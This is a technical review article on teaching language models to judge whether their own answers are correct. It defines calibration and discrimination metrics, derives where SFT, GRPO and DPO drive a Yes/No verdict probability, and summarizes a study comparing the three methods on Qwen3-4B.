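# Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO for teaching language models to judge their own answers

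## What it means for a model to judge its own answer

Self-assessment is a model's judgement of whether its own answer is correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930, and it answers Sinclair Lewis. The same model is then asked, "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No", and its reply is the verdict.

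If a model can reliably judge its own answers, users know which ones to check, and a program built around the model can look something up or call in a person when the model's confidence is low. Developers rarely publish how reliable these judgements are. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no measurement of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers who want to train models to judge their own answers mostly choose among supervised fine-tuning (SFT), group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO), and their published results differ on which works best.

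### Answering well and knowing it

Answering questions correctly and judging those answers are separate abilities. A model that is right on 40% of questions could identify exactly which answers are wrong, while a model that is right on 90% might be unable to do so. Training can also change one ability without changing the other.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct solutions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to solve more problems but became no better at checking its own solutions. Its accuracy at judging another model's solutions also barely changed, from 45.58% to 45.95%, whereas training it on judging instead raised that accuracy to 62.31%. In the largest model, however, with 7 billion parameters, learning to solve problems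 raised correct judgements from 64.46% to 68.84%, almost as high as training on judging did (69.50%).

Chen and colleagues also found that training a model to judge made it answer better, so their experiment does not show self-assessment improving alone. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked a model trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew each answer. They measured how well its Yes and No replies separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy on the trivia fell from 42.86% to 41.86%. This task is related to self-assessment but differs from it, because the model replied without seeing its own answer. The training made random changes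 to the model's weights and moved towards the variants that scored best, which is a different method from the three above.

Counting correct verdicts can hide all this. As Park and colleagues point out, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly gets 90% of its verdicts right by saying Yes every time. In their tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the right verdict on 90.71% of questions, the best of the three commercial models. But it had answered 92.68% of the questions correctly, so saying Yes every time would have scored higher. It came last of the three on the separation scale, at 0.68.

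### Where to read the confidence

A bare Yes also doesn't show how close the model came to answering No. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers have three ways to get a graded confidence from those probabilities or from the text itself.

**Verdict probability** comes from the follow-up question. It is the probability the model puts on Yes, divided by the sum for Yes and No:

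$$v = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If a model puts 0.60 on Yes, 0.15 on No and 0.25 on other tokens, the verdict probability is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. A value of 0.05 is a firm No. Xie and colleagues take these probabilities from the first token of the reply, so the check takes very little compute. They found that dividing by the combined probability of Yes and No noticeably improved how well the score ranked right answers above wrong ones in some models, and hardly changed it in others.

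**Answer probability** is the probability the model put on the answer it chose, such as the letter B in a multiple-choice test, so it needs no follow-up question. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, and recasts questions with longer answers as lettered options so that the answer is always a single token. Free-form answers are harder to measure this way because the same answer can be worded differently. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a multiple-choice test that has an extra option synonymous with an existing one. A sensible model would split its probability between the two, so each would look doubtful even if the model is confident in the meaning they share. Free text has many such synonyms,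 and longer phrasings lose probability simply because they are longer.

**Stated confidence** is a number the model writes in its output, such as "Confidence: 61%". A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), contains the question, the model's own full response and a request for a score from 0 to 100. Anyone who can read the output can use this number, including users of commercial systems that don't expose token probabilities. Untrained models mostly set it too high, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

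The three readings can differ for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have sound token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse. Researchers have not agreed on which is better in general, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the winner can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same. Evidence that a training method improves one reading therefore does not show whether it improves the other two.

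### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be good in two senses. The model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct response and 99% on every wrong one. This person discriminates perfectly, but their 99% confidence is badly calibrated because none of those responses are correct.

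Three standard scores measure these properties. Each uses only a confidence $c_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ for every answer, where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence. In each group it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

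$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence ($c^+$) than a random wrong one ($c^-$), with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^+ = c^-)$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

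$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For both ECE and the Brier score, lower is better. A model that always reports 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25.

Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get seven right. The constant model reports a confidence of 0.7 every time. The ranking model reports 0.99 on its seven correct answers and 0.90 on its three wrong ones.

| | Constant model | Ranking model |
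|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 7 correct answers | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on the 3 wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.277 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.243 |

The constant model's answers all fall into one group, with accuracy 0.7 and confidence 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, all tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

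For the ranking model, the group at 0.99 has accuracy 1 and a gap of 0.01, while the group at 0.90 has accuracy 0 and a gap of 0.90. The weighted average gap is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. All 21 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.90²) / 10 = 0.243.

The constant model has a perfect ECE but is useless for finding errors, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. Any threshold for sending answers to a human reviewer sends all ten or none. With the ranking model, a threshold of 0.95 sends only the three wrong answers. The ranking model's scores are also easy to correct, since relabelling 0.99 as 1 and 0.90 as 0 would make every score perfect. No relabelling can make the constant model's scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yaldiz and colleagues therefore treat a model whose confidence values cluster tightly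 as uncalibrated for practical purposes, whatever its ECE.

The Brier score depends on both properties. When all the answers in a group share one confidence value, the group's score equals the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). The constant model's 0.21 comes entirely from the second term (0.7 × 0.3), which penalizes giving right and wrong answers the same confidence. The ranking model's 0.243 comes entirely from the first. The Brier score is also a strictly proper scoring rule, so only reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score.

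Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how answers are grouped. If all ten of the ranking model's answers are put in a single group from 0.9 to 1, average confidence is 0.963 and accuracy is 0.7, so ECE drops from 0.277 to 0.263. ECE also changes with accuracy. A model that gives every answer confidence 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate, so training that only improves its answers will lower its ECE without changing its self-assessment.

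AUROC also depends on accuracy. Servajean and Servajean argue that how well a model does the task limits how much information it has for judging its own answers, so a difference in AUROC between two models may only reflect a difference in skill at the task. They borrow a remedy from psychology, which is to compare a model's discrimination with what an ideal observer of equal skill could achieve. This matters when comparing training methods, because a method that changes a model's verdicts often changes its answers too.

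### Origins

Much of this work goes back to two papers from 2022. In one of them, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked Anthropic models questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. They named the probability on "True" P(True), and it is the forerunner of verdict probability. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and was usually near 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than AUROC. Kapoor and colleagues have since shown that fine-tuning on a thousand graded answers is enough to outperform prompting alone.

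Kadavath and colleagues also noticed that models tend to judge their own answers more plausible. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect for questions about medical images. In all six models it tested, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the model had produced that answer itself.

Work on training models to state their confidence begins with Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They kept the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 to arithmetic questions fixed and trained only the confidence it stated after each answer. The training label was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so if it solved 30% of one kind of subtraction problem, the label was 30%. After training on addition and subtraction, the model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.220 on a set of questions with several correct answers,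 compared with 0.341 for the best constant confidence from the training set. On multiplication and division, it was no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153). Later work, such as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), applies the idea to models that reason at length before answering.

### The data each method consumes

Lin and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which they called less principled than reinforcement learning but easier to carry out. For self-assessment, each training example contains a question, the model's answer and a target output, which is the correct verdict on that answer. The trainer gets the verdict by checking the answer against a key, and training makes the model more likely to give that verdict.

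In GRPO, the model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and a program or a second model scores each one. Training then makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method with solutions to mathematics problems as the outputs, but they can also be verdicts, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

DPO trains a model on ranked pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to learn from people's choices between two responses. If the model's answer about Sinclair Lewis is right, "Yes" is the preferred output and "No" is the rejected one.

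Both DPO and the original form of GRPO limit how far the trained model can drift from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. But DPO uses pairs prepared before training, while GRPO keeps drawing new samples from the model as it changes, so what the model learns from next depends on the verdicts it currently gives.

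## What each objective asks of a Yes-or-No verdict

Suppose a model has given 100 answers that it cannot tell apart, and 70 of them are correct. It therefore gives them all the same probability of a Yes verdict, and it is calibrated if that probability is 0.7. SFT, GRPO and DPO each optimise a different quantity, and we can use calculus to find the best probability under each.

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers in the pool, $q$ is the trained model's probability of saying Yes, and $q_0$ is the same probability for the reference model. The derivations assume that the model replies only Yes or No, that training can set $q$ for this pool without affecting any other, and that training continues until the objective stops improving. Real training meets none of these assumptions fully.

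Much of the algebra is simpler in log-odds, written $\text{logit}\,q = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. This is 0 when $q$ is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. The logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds back into a probability.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The target output is Yes for a share $p$ of the answers and No for the rest. SFT minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target, which averages over the pool to

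$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this loss is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{SFT}}}{dq} = -\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the verdict probability $q$ is negative when $q$ is below the true share of correct answers $p$, positive when $q$ is above $p$, and zero only at $q = p$. The best verdict probability is therefore $p$.

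This loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. With $p = 0.7$, a model that reports 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that reports 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, nearly all of it from the 30% of answers that are wrong. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. Yaldiz and colleagues use the same loss on the single token that gives a multiple-choice answer, and they attribute their SFT models' good calibration to this loss.

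### GRPO with a binary reward

In GRPO the model samples a group of verdicts on one answer, each worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Across the pool, Yes is right with probability $p$ and No with probability $1-p$, so the expected reward is

$$J = qp + (1-q)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

This is a straight line in $q$ with slope $2p-1$, so it has no peak between 0 and 1. The best $q$ is 1 if more than half the answers are correct and 0 if fewer than half are.

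When 70% of answers are correct ($p = 0.7$), a model that always says Yes gets an average reward of 0.7. A calibrated model, which says Yes 70% of the time, gets only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. GRPO rewards each sampled verdict for being correct, so always choosing the likelier verdict maximizes the average reward. The verdict probability therefore saturates, and becomes the same for a pool with 55% correct answers as for one with 95%.

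A binary reward also gives the model little incentive to distinguish between answers, because a distinction raises the reward only if it puts some answers' probability of being correct on the other side of 50%. Suppose the model could learn to split the 70% pool into two equal halves, one 90% correct and the other 50%. Saying Yes to everything would still earn the best possible average reward, 0.7, so the split would gain nothing. Under SFT, the same split would lower the best achievable loss from 0.61 to 0.51.

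Answer probability also saturates, but an option doesn't have to be correct more than half the time for this to happen. If option B is correct for 40% of a pool of indistinguishable questions and no other option is correct more often, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on B.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The original GRPO subtracts a penalty, with weight $b$, for departing from the reference model. The textbook penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. With it, the objective becomes

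$$J_b = (2p-1)\,q - b\left[q\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right] + \text{constant}$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $(2p-1) - b\,(\text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,q_0) = 0$, and so

$$\text{logit}\,q = \text{logit}\,q_0 + \frac{2p-1}{b}$$

The verdict probability now stays between 0 and 1, and $b$ determines how close it gets to either. Xie and colleagues set $b$ to 0.001. For a pool with $p = 0.55$, the log-odds then shift by 0.1 / 0.001 = 100, which makes the verdict practically certain. Moving from $q = 0.5$ to $q = 1$ adds a penalty of only 0.0007, while the expected reward rises by 0.05. Yaldiz and colleagues drop the penalty altogether, which they describe as common practice.

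With the same binary reward but a much larger $b$ of 0.5, verdict probabilities would be close to calibrated if the reference model were undecided ($q_0 = 0.5$). Pools with $p$ of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.9 would get verdict probabilities of 0.55, 0.69 and 0.83.

The penalty in the published version of GRPO differs from the textbook one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that its gradient matches that of the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the trained model's. They say it is unclear whether the designers intended this. For groups of two verdicts, their condition for training to settle is

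$$(2p-1)\,q(1-q) = b\,(q - q_0)$$

When $p$ is above one half, the solution is

$$q = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - c + \sqrt{(1-c)^2 + 4c\,q_0}\right), \qquad c = \frac{b}{2p-1}$$

The reverse divergence grows without limit as the trained model's probability for a verdict approaches zero while the reference model's does not, so saturation is milder. With $b = 0.001$ and $q_0 = 0.5$, the 55% pool gets 0.995. Vojnovic and Yun mention a default $b$ of 0.04 in TRL, a widely used training library, and at that value the pool would get 0.84. Saturation returns with larger groups, and extending Vojnovic and Yun's large-group analysis to this pool gives 0.99998 at $b = 0.001$.

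### DPO

Each DPO pair sets the right verdict on an answer against the wrong one. DPO compares how far the trained model has moved from the reference model on the two outputs, and with only two outputs this reduces to the shift in log-odds, $h = \text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,q_0$. The average loss over the pool is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -p\ln\sigma(bh) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-bh)$$

This is the SFT loss with $\sigma(bh)$ in place of $q$, so its minimum is at $\sigma(bh) = p$. Solving for $q$ gives

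$$\text{logit}\,q = \text{logit}\,q_0 + \frac{\text{logit}\,p}{b}$$

The formula is this simple because there are only two outputs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that, in general, DPO has a unique optimum but usually no closed-form expression for it.

DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of Yes by the true odds raised to the power $1/b$, or $(p/(1-p))^{1/b}$. Xie and colleagues used $b = 0.05$, which makes the exponent 20. With $b = 1$ and $q_0 = 0.5$, DPO would give $q = p$.

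The DPO formula resembles the one for GRPO with the textbook penalty because Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same penalised objective. In both, the shift in log-odds is the gap in reward between Yes and No, divided by $b$. In GRPO, this gap is how much more often Yes is right than No, $2p-1$. In DPO, it is the reward gap implied by the preferences, $\text{logit}\,p$. When $p$ is near one half, $\text{logit}\,p$ is about twice $2p-1$, so at equal $b$ DPO moves the log-odds about twice as far.

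The table gives the best $q$ under each objective for an undecided reference model, using Xie and colleagues' settings ($b = 0.001$ for GRPO and 0.05 for DPO).

| Share correct, $p$ | SFT | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, textbook KL penalty | GRPO, published penalty, groups of two | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | $1 - 4\times10^{-44}$ | 0.9950 | 0.982 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | $1 - 2\times10^{-174}$ | 0.9988 | 0.99999996 |
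| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | $1 - 4\times10^{-348}$ | 0.9994 | $1 - 8\times10^{-20}$ |

In every column except GRPO without a penalty, a higher $p$ gives a higher $q$. The ranking of the pools survives even though the numbers are far too high, and for DPO the true share can in principle be recovered by comparing the trained model with its reference:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(b\,(\text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,q_0)\bigr)$$

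A DPO-trained model with $q = 0.982$ has log-odds of 4.01, compared with 0 for the reference model. Multiplying the difference by 0.05 gives 0.20, and $\sigma(0.20) = 0.55$.

Recovering the 0.9 is difficult in practice for two reasons. First, it requires measuring a probability of No as small as $8\times10^{-20}$. Xie and colleagues read only the twenty most likely tokens and count any other as zero, so the log-odds would be infinite if No were not among them. Second, the formula assumes that training has reached its optimum. If training stops when the 90% pool has reached $q = 0.99$, the formula returns 0.56 instead of 0.9.

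### How hard each method pushes

Training changes a model in small steps, so the route to the optimum matters as well. The push on a pool is the slope of the objective with respect to $\text{logit}\,q$. It is positive when training is raising the probability of Yes. For SFT the push is $p - q$, which reverses as soon as $q$ passes $p$. For GRPO without a penalty, and before any rescaling of rewards, it is

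$$(2p-1)\,q(1-q)$$

This never changes sign, but it fades as $q$ nears 0 or 1. GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. All the verdicts in a group concern the same answer, so the rewards differ only where the verdicts do, and in a large group their standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Dividing by it gives

$$(2p-1)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The division doesn't change the end points, because the sign of the push still depends only on $2p-1$. It doubles the push at $q = 0.5$ and multiplies it by about ten at $q = 0.99$. With small steps of equal size, going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about 5.5 times as many steps without the division.

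DPO's push is $b\,(p - \sigma(bh))$. The next table compares all four pushes for the 70% pool, with $q_0 = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$ for DPO. The learning rate also scales each column, so changes down a column are more informative than differences across a row.

| Current $q$ | SFT | GRPO, undivided | GRPO, divided | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.100 | +0.200 | +0.0100 |
| 0.70 | 0 | +0.084 | +0.183 | +0.0095 |
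| 0.90 | −0.20 | +0.036 | +0.120 | +0.0086 |
| 0.99 | −0.29 | +0.004 | +0.040 | +0.0071 |

At the start, all four objectives push $q$ in the same direction, and each push is proportional to $2p-1$. Once $q$ reaches 0.7, SFT begins to push it in the opposite direction, while DPO still has more than two thirds of its initial strength at $q = 0.99$.

The divided column assumes very large groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact update for a finite group. If $k$ of $G$ outputs are right, the update on a single Yes-or-No choice has size $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is zero when the outputs are all right or all wrong. With groups of eight, the average push is 93% of the large-group value at $q = 0.5$ but only 54% at $q = 0.95$. At $q = 0.99$, about 92% of groups of eight are unanimous and produce no update from the reward. Xie and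 colleagues used groups of eight, so their push would have been weaker than the large-group formula predicts when $q$ was near 0 or 1.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

Several papers argue that GRPO and DPO are nearly the same method. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewrites GRPO's objective for binary rewards as the average over a group's right outputs minus the average over its wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. DPO also learns from a contrast, between the two outputs in a pair. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO as a contrastive loss whose weights adapt during training. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with binary rewards and without clipping (GRPO's cap on the size of an update), the two gradients combine the same differences between right and wrong outputs and differ only in the positive weights they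 give them.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea by shrinking GRPO's groups from sixteen outputs to two, the smallest number that allows a contrast. On mathematics problems, the smaller groups retained 98.1% of the larger groups' average performance with 12.5% of the sampled outputs and 21% of the training time. This is good evidence that learning to solve problems depends mostly on the contrast between outputs. But the experiment compared only forms of GRPO and measured only whether the models solved the problems, so it provides no evidence about confidence.

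Every method here pushes the verdict towards Yes when the answer is correct and towards No when it is wrong. The weights on these two pushes determine the verdict probability, which settles where the pushes balance across the pool. If a fraction $p$ of the answers in the pool are correct, this happens when $p$ times the weight on correct answers equals $1-p$ times the weight on wrong ones.

| Method | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer | Balance |
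|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | $1-q$ | $q$ | $q = p$ |
| GRPO, undivided | $q(1-q)$ | $q(1-q)$ | none, unless $p = 0.5$ |
| GRPO, divided | $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ | $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ | none, unless $p = 0.5$ |
| DPO | $b\,\sigma(-bh)$ | $b\,\sigma(bh)$ | $\sigma(bh) = p$ |

GRPO's two weights are always equal, so without a penalty, training pushes the model entirely toward the more common label. DPO's weights depend on how far the model has moved from its reference, and the pushes toward Yes and No eventually balance, although with a small $b$ this happens only at an extreme $q$. SFT also belongs to this family, since raising the probability of Yes in a two-way choice lowers the probability of No. GRPO and DPO are therefore equivalent up to positive weights, but by the same standard both are equivalent to SFT, which has a calibrated optimum.

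GRPO samples new outputs during training, which Wu and colleagues also count as a difference from DPO. With long solutions, this sampling can produce outputs that no prepared pair contains. A Yes-or-No verdict has only two possible outputs, so sampling can only change how often the model gets a contrast to learn from. Once the model outputs Yes 99% of the time, most GRPO groups contain only Yes, whereas every DPO pair still contains both.

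### Does maximum likelihood calibrate and reward maximisation not?

Xie and colleagues make a general argument from these objectives. SFT finds the model under which the training data are most probable (maximum-likelihood estimation), which makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. GRPO raises the probability of outputs that earn more reward, so even a slight advantage builds up towards certainty. DPO also uses maximum-likelihood estimation, but it fits the probability that one output is preferred to another, which leaves the probability of the output itself uncalibrated. The formulas above support all three claims at the settings they used, but the general conclusion needs several further conditions.

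Xie and colleagues state that the training data must represent the real task. SFT matches the share of correct answers in its training set, and the trainer chooses what goes into that set. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the trainer balances the data so that half the answers are correct. This divides the odds of a correct answer in every pool by nine. A pool that is really 90% correct gets a verdict probability of 0.5, and one that is 99% correct gets 0.92. These probabilities still rank the pools correctly, but they are no longer calibrated. Under GRPO, the same balancing would raise the share of correct answers a pool needs for a Yes from 50% to 90%.

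The model must also be able to give different pools different probabilities. If it could learn only one verdict probability for all its answers, SFT would set that probability to the overall accuracy. This would satisfy the theory but be useless for finding errors, like the constant model in the earlier example. With more capacity, the SFT loss favours finer distinctions, but it can't supply information that the model lacks.

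Too much capacity causes the opposite problem. Each training answer has a single label, so a model that memorises its examples in effect treats each answer as its own pool, where $p$ is either 0 or 1. The SFT loss is then lowest when the verdicts are fully saturated, and the model may carry that certainty over to new answers. Xie and colleagues trained for 1,600 steps of 32 examples on a set of 35,000, or about one and a half passes, which leaves little chance to memorise them. DPO can also saturate, since $\text{logit}\,p$ has no upper limit as $p$ approaches 1. GRPO's shift under the textbook penalty can't exceed $1/b$, but at $b = 0.001$ that limit is too high to help.

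*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that a binary reward need not cause the overconfidence, contrary to the argument. The paper keeps the reward of 1 or 0 but divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. As the groups grow, training then maximises the log probability of success rather than the probability itself, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. *RL2ML* (2026) relies on the same result, that averaging the gradients of only the successful samples estimates the maximum-likelihood gradient.

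Applied to verdicts, this change removes the saturation. The probability of a right verdict is $q$ on a correct answer and $1-q$ on a wrong one, so the average objective is

$$p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

This is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, and its optimum is $q = p$. Dividing by the average gives extra weight to correct verdicts that the model rarely produces. If the model nearly always says Yes, an occasional correct No gets a large weight and pushes the model back toward saying No more often, which GRPO does not do.

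Finite groups only partly achieve this. The paper's weights imply that groups of eight would give the 70% pool a verdict probability of 0.72, but the probability would still saturate at 1 for any pool more than seven eighths correct. The paper did not test verdicts or measure calibration, but it reports that GRPO drove the model's success rates on individual prompts towards 0 and 1, while the new method kept them spread out. In an image-classification test where exact maximum likelihood was possible, the new method closely matched it given enough samples. The saturation therefore comes from using an objective that is linear in the verdict's probability. A reward that depends on a stated number can avoid saturation in another way.

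The formulas describe where training converges, but a real run may stop well before that. Suppose GRPO, without a penalty and with large groups, starts from $q = 0.5$ and stops when the 90% pool reaches 0.99. By the formula for the push, the 70% pool would be at 0.96 and the 55% pool at 0.76. These values are overconfident but still graded and in the right order.

Some of the saturation in a GRPO-trained model may be left over from earlier training. Xie and colleagues began with a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and its verdict probabilities were close to 0 or 1 on many answers. If $q_0$ is 0.999 for a pool of mostly wrong answers, more than 99% of groups of eight are unanimous, so GRPO can hardly correct the verdict.

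The results of Xie and colleagues partly match the theory. After GRPO and DPO, the verdict probability on trivia questions jumped from near 0 to near 1 at an accuracy of about 50%, as the formulas predict, whereas the starting model's had jumped at a lower accuracy. But DPO's average AUROC was lower than SFT's, even though DPO's theoretical optimum ranks the pools just as well as SFT's when the reference model treats the pools alike.

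## The direct comparison on one model

Those results come from an experiment by Xie, Liu and Yao at Amazon, who trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with SFT, GRPO and DPO. Each copy trained for the same number of steps on data built from the same examples. The researchers then tested the three copies and the starting model on seven tasks.

### The tasks and the training data

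Four of the tasks offer a fixed set of answers. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, AG News has news articles to sort into four categories, CommonsenseQA has everyday-knowledge questions with five options, and HellaSwag has sentences to complete with the best of four endings. For these tasks, Xie and colleagues used the answer probability as the model's confidence instead of asking the model to judge its answer.

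The other three tasks need a written answer. They are GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions; and TriviaQA with up to five retrieved documents in the prompt, which may or may not contain the answer. Xie and colleagues used the verdict probability for these three tasks, which are the only ones that test whether a model can give a verdict on its own answer.

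Xie and colleagues used the published labels as training targets for the four fixed-answer tasks. For mathematics and trivia, they used self-distillation, which takes the targets from the model's own outputs. They sampled several solutions to each mathematics problem and kept the first with the right final number. For trivia, they sampled until an output contained an accepted answer. SFT on the model's own solutions to GSM8K problems raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.62%, while SFT on the dataset's original solutions, whose reasoning differs from the model's own, cut it to 83.09%.

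The self-assessment examples also came from the model's own samples. Xie and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers to mathematics and trivia questions. The correct verdict was Yes for a right answer and No for a wrong one. The proportions matter because SFT reproduces the share of correct answers in its training data. After SFT, the model's verdict probability averaged 0.93 on GSM8K test problems, and 95% of its answers were right, so the GSM8K training mix was probably close to the model's real accuracy. An even mix would have made that average much lower. Chen and colleagues, who also used GRPO to train models to judge their own solutions, balanced and filtered their examples first.

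The training data for all three methods included ordinary questions as well as judging tasks, so each copy of the model learned to answer and to judge at the same time. GRPO gave a binary reward for each correct answer or verdict. DPO trained the model to prefer the SFT target to a wrong output.

### Averages over seven tasks

SFT had the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE on all seven tasks. The first three rows below give averages over the seven tasks. The remaining rows split the tasks by the kind of confidence measured, with averages recomputed from the results for each task. The starting model's accuracy, and its ECE in the split rows, come from the published table of confidence groups.

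| | Start | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All seven tasks:** accuracy | 78.2% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| AUROC | 0.806 | 0.879 | 0.809 | 0.785 |
| ECE | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| **Four tasks, answer probability:** accuracy | 82.0% | 88.7% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ECE | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| **Three tasks, verdict probability:** accuracy | 73.1% | 73.1% | 74.0% | 73.0% |
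| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| ECE | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The gain from SFT is large for this test. Xie and colleagues tested a much bigger model, Qwen3-30B, without further training, and its average AUROC was 0.810, barely above the 4-billion-parameter model's starting value.

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that "GRPO and DPO degraded confidence reliability". This is true compared with SFT, but compared with the starting model it is true only of DPO's AUROC, which fell by 0.021. GRPO left average AUROC almost unchanged, and ECE improved under both methods on all seven tasks. The researchers are more careful in the body of the paper, where they describe GRPO's AUROC as comparable to the starting model's and attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy.

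That explanation works for the four fixed-answer tasks. After GRPO, the answer probability was close to 1 almost everywhere, so ECE was nearly the same as the error rate. On BoolQ, for example, the model got 12.3% of questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.120. The explanation doesn't work for TriviaQA without documents. GRPO raised accuracy there by only 0.2 percentage points, but ECE fell from about 0.255 to 0.191, so something about the verdicts must have changed.

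### The three tasks with verdicts

GRPO improved discrimination on all three self-assessment tasks. AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.799 on GSM8K, from 0.829 to 0.869 on TriviaQA, and from 0.863 to 0.886 on TriviaQA with documents. The seven-task average does not show these gains because answer probability got slightly worse, mostly on AG News, where AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.700. The average is therefore misleading about whether GRPO can teach a model to judge its answers.

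The 0.026 gain in AUROC on GSM8K could easily be chance, because the GRPO model got only about 77 of the 1,319 test problems wrong.

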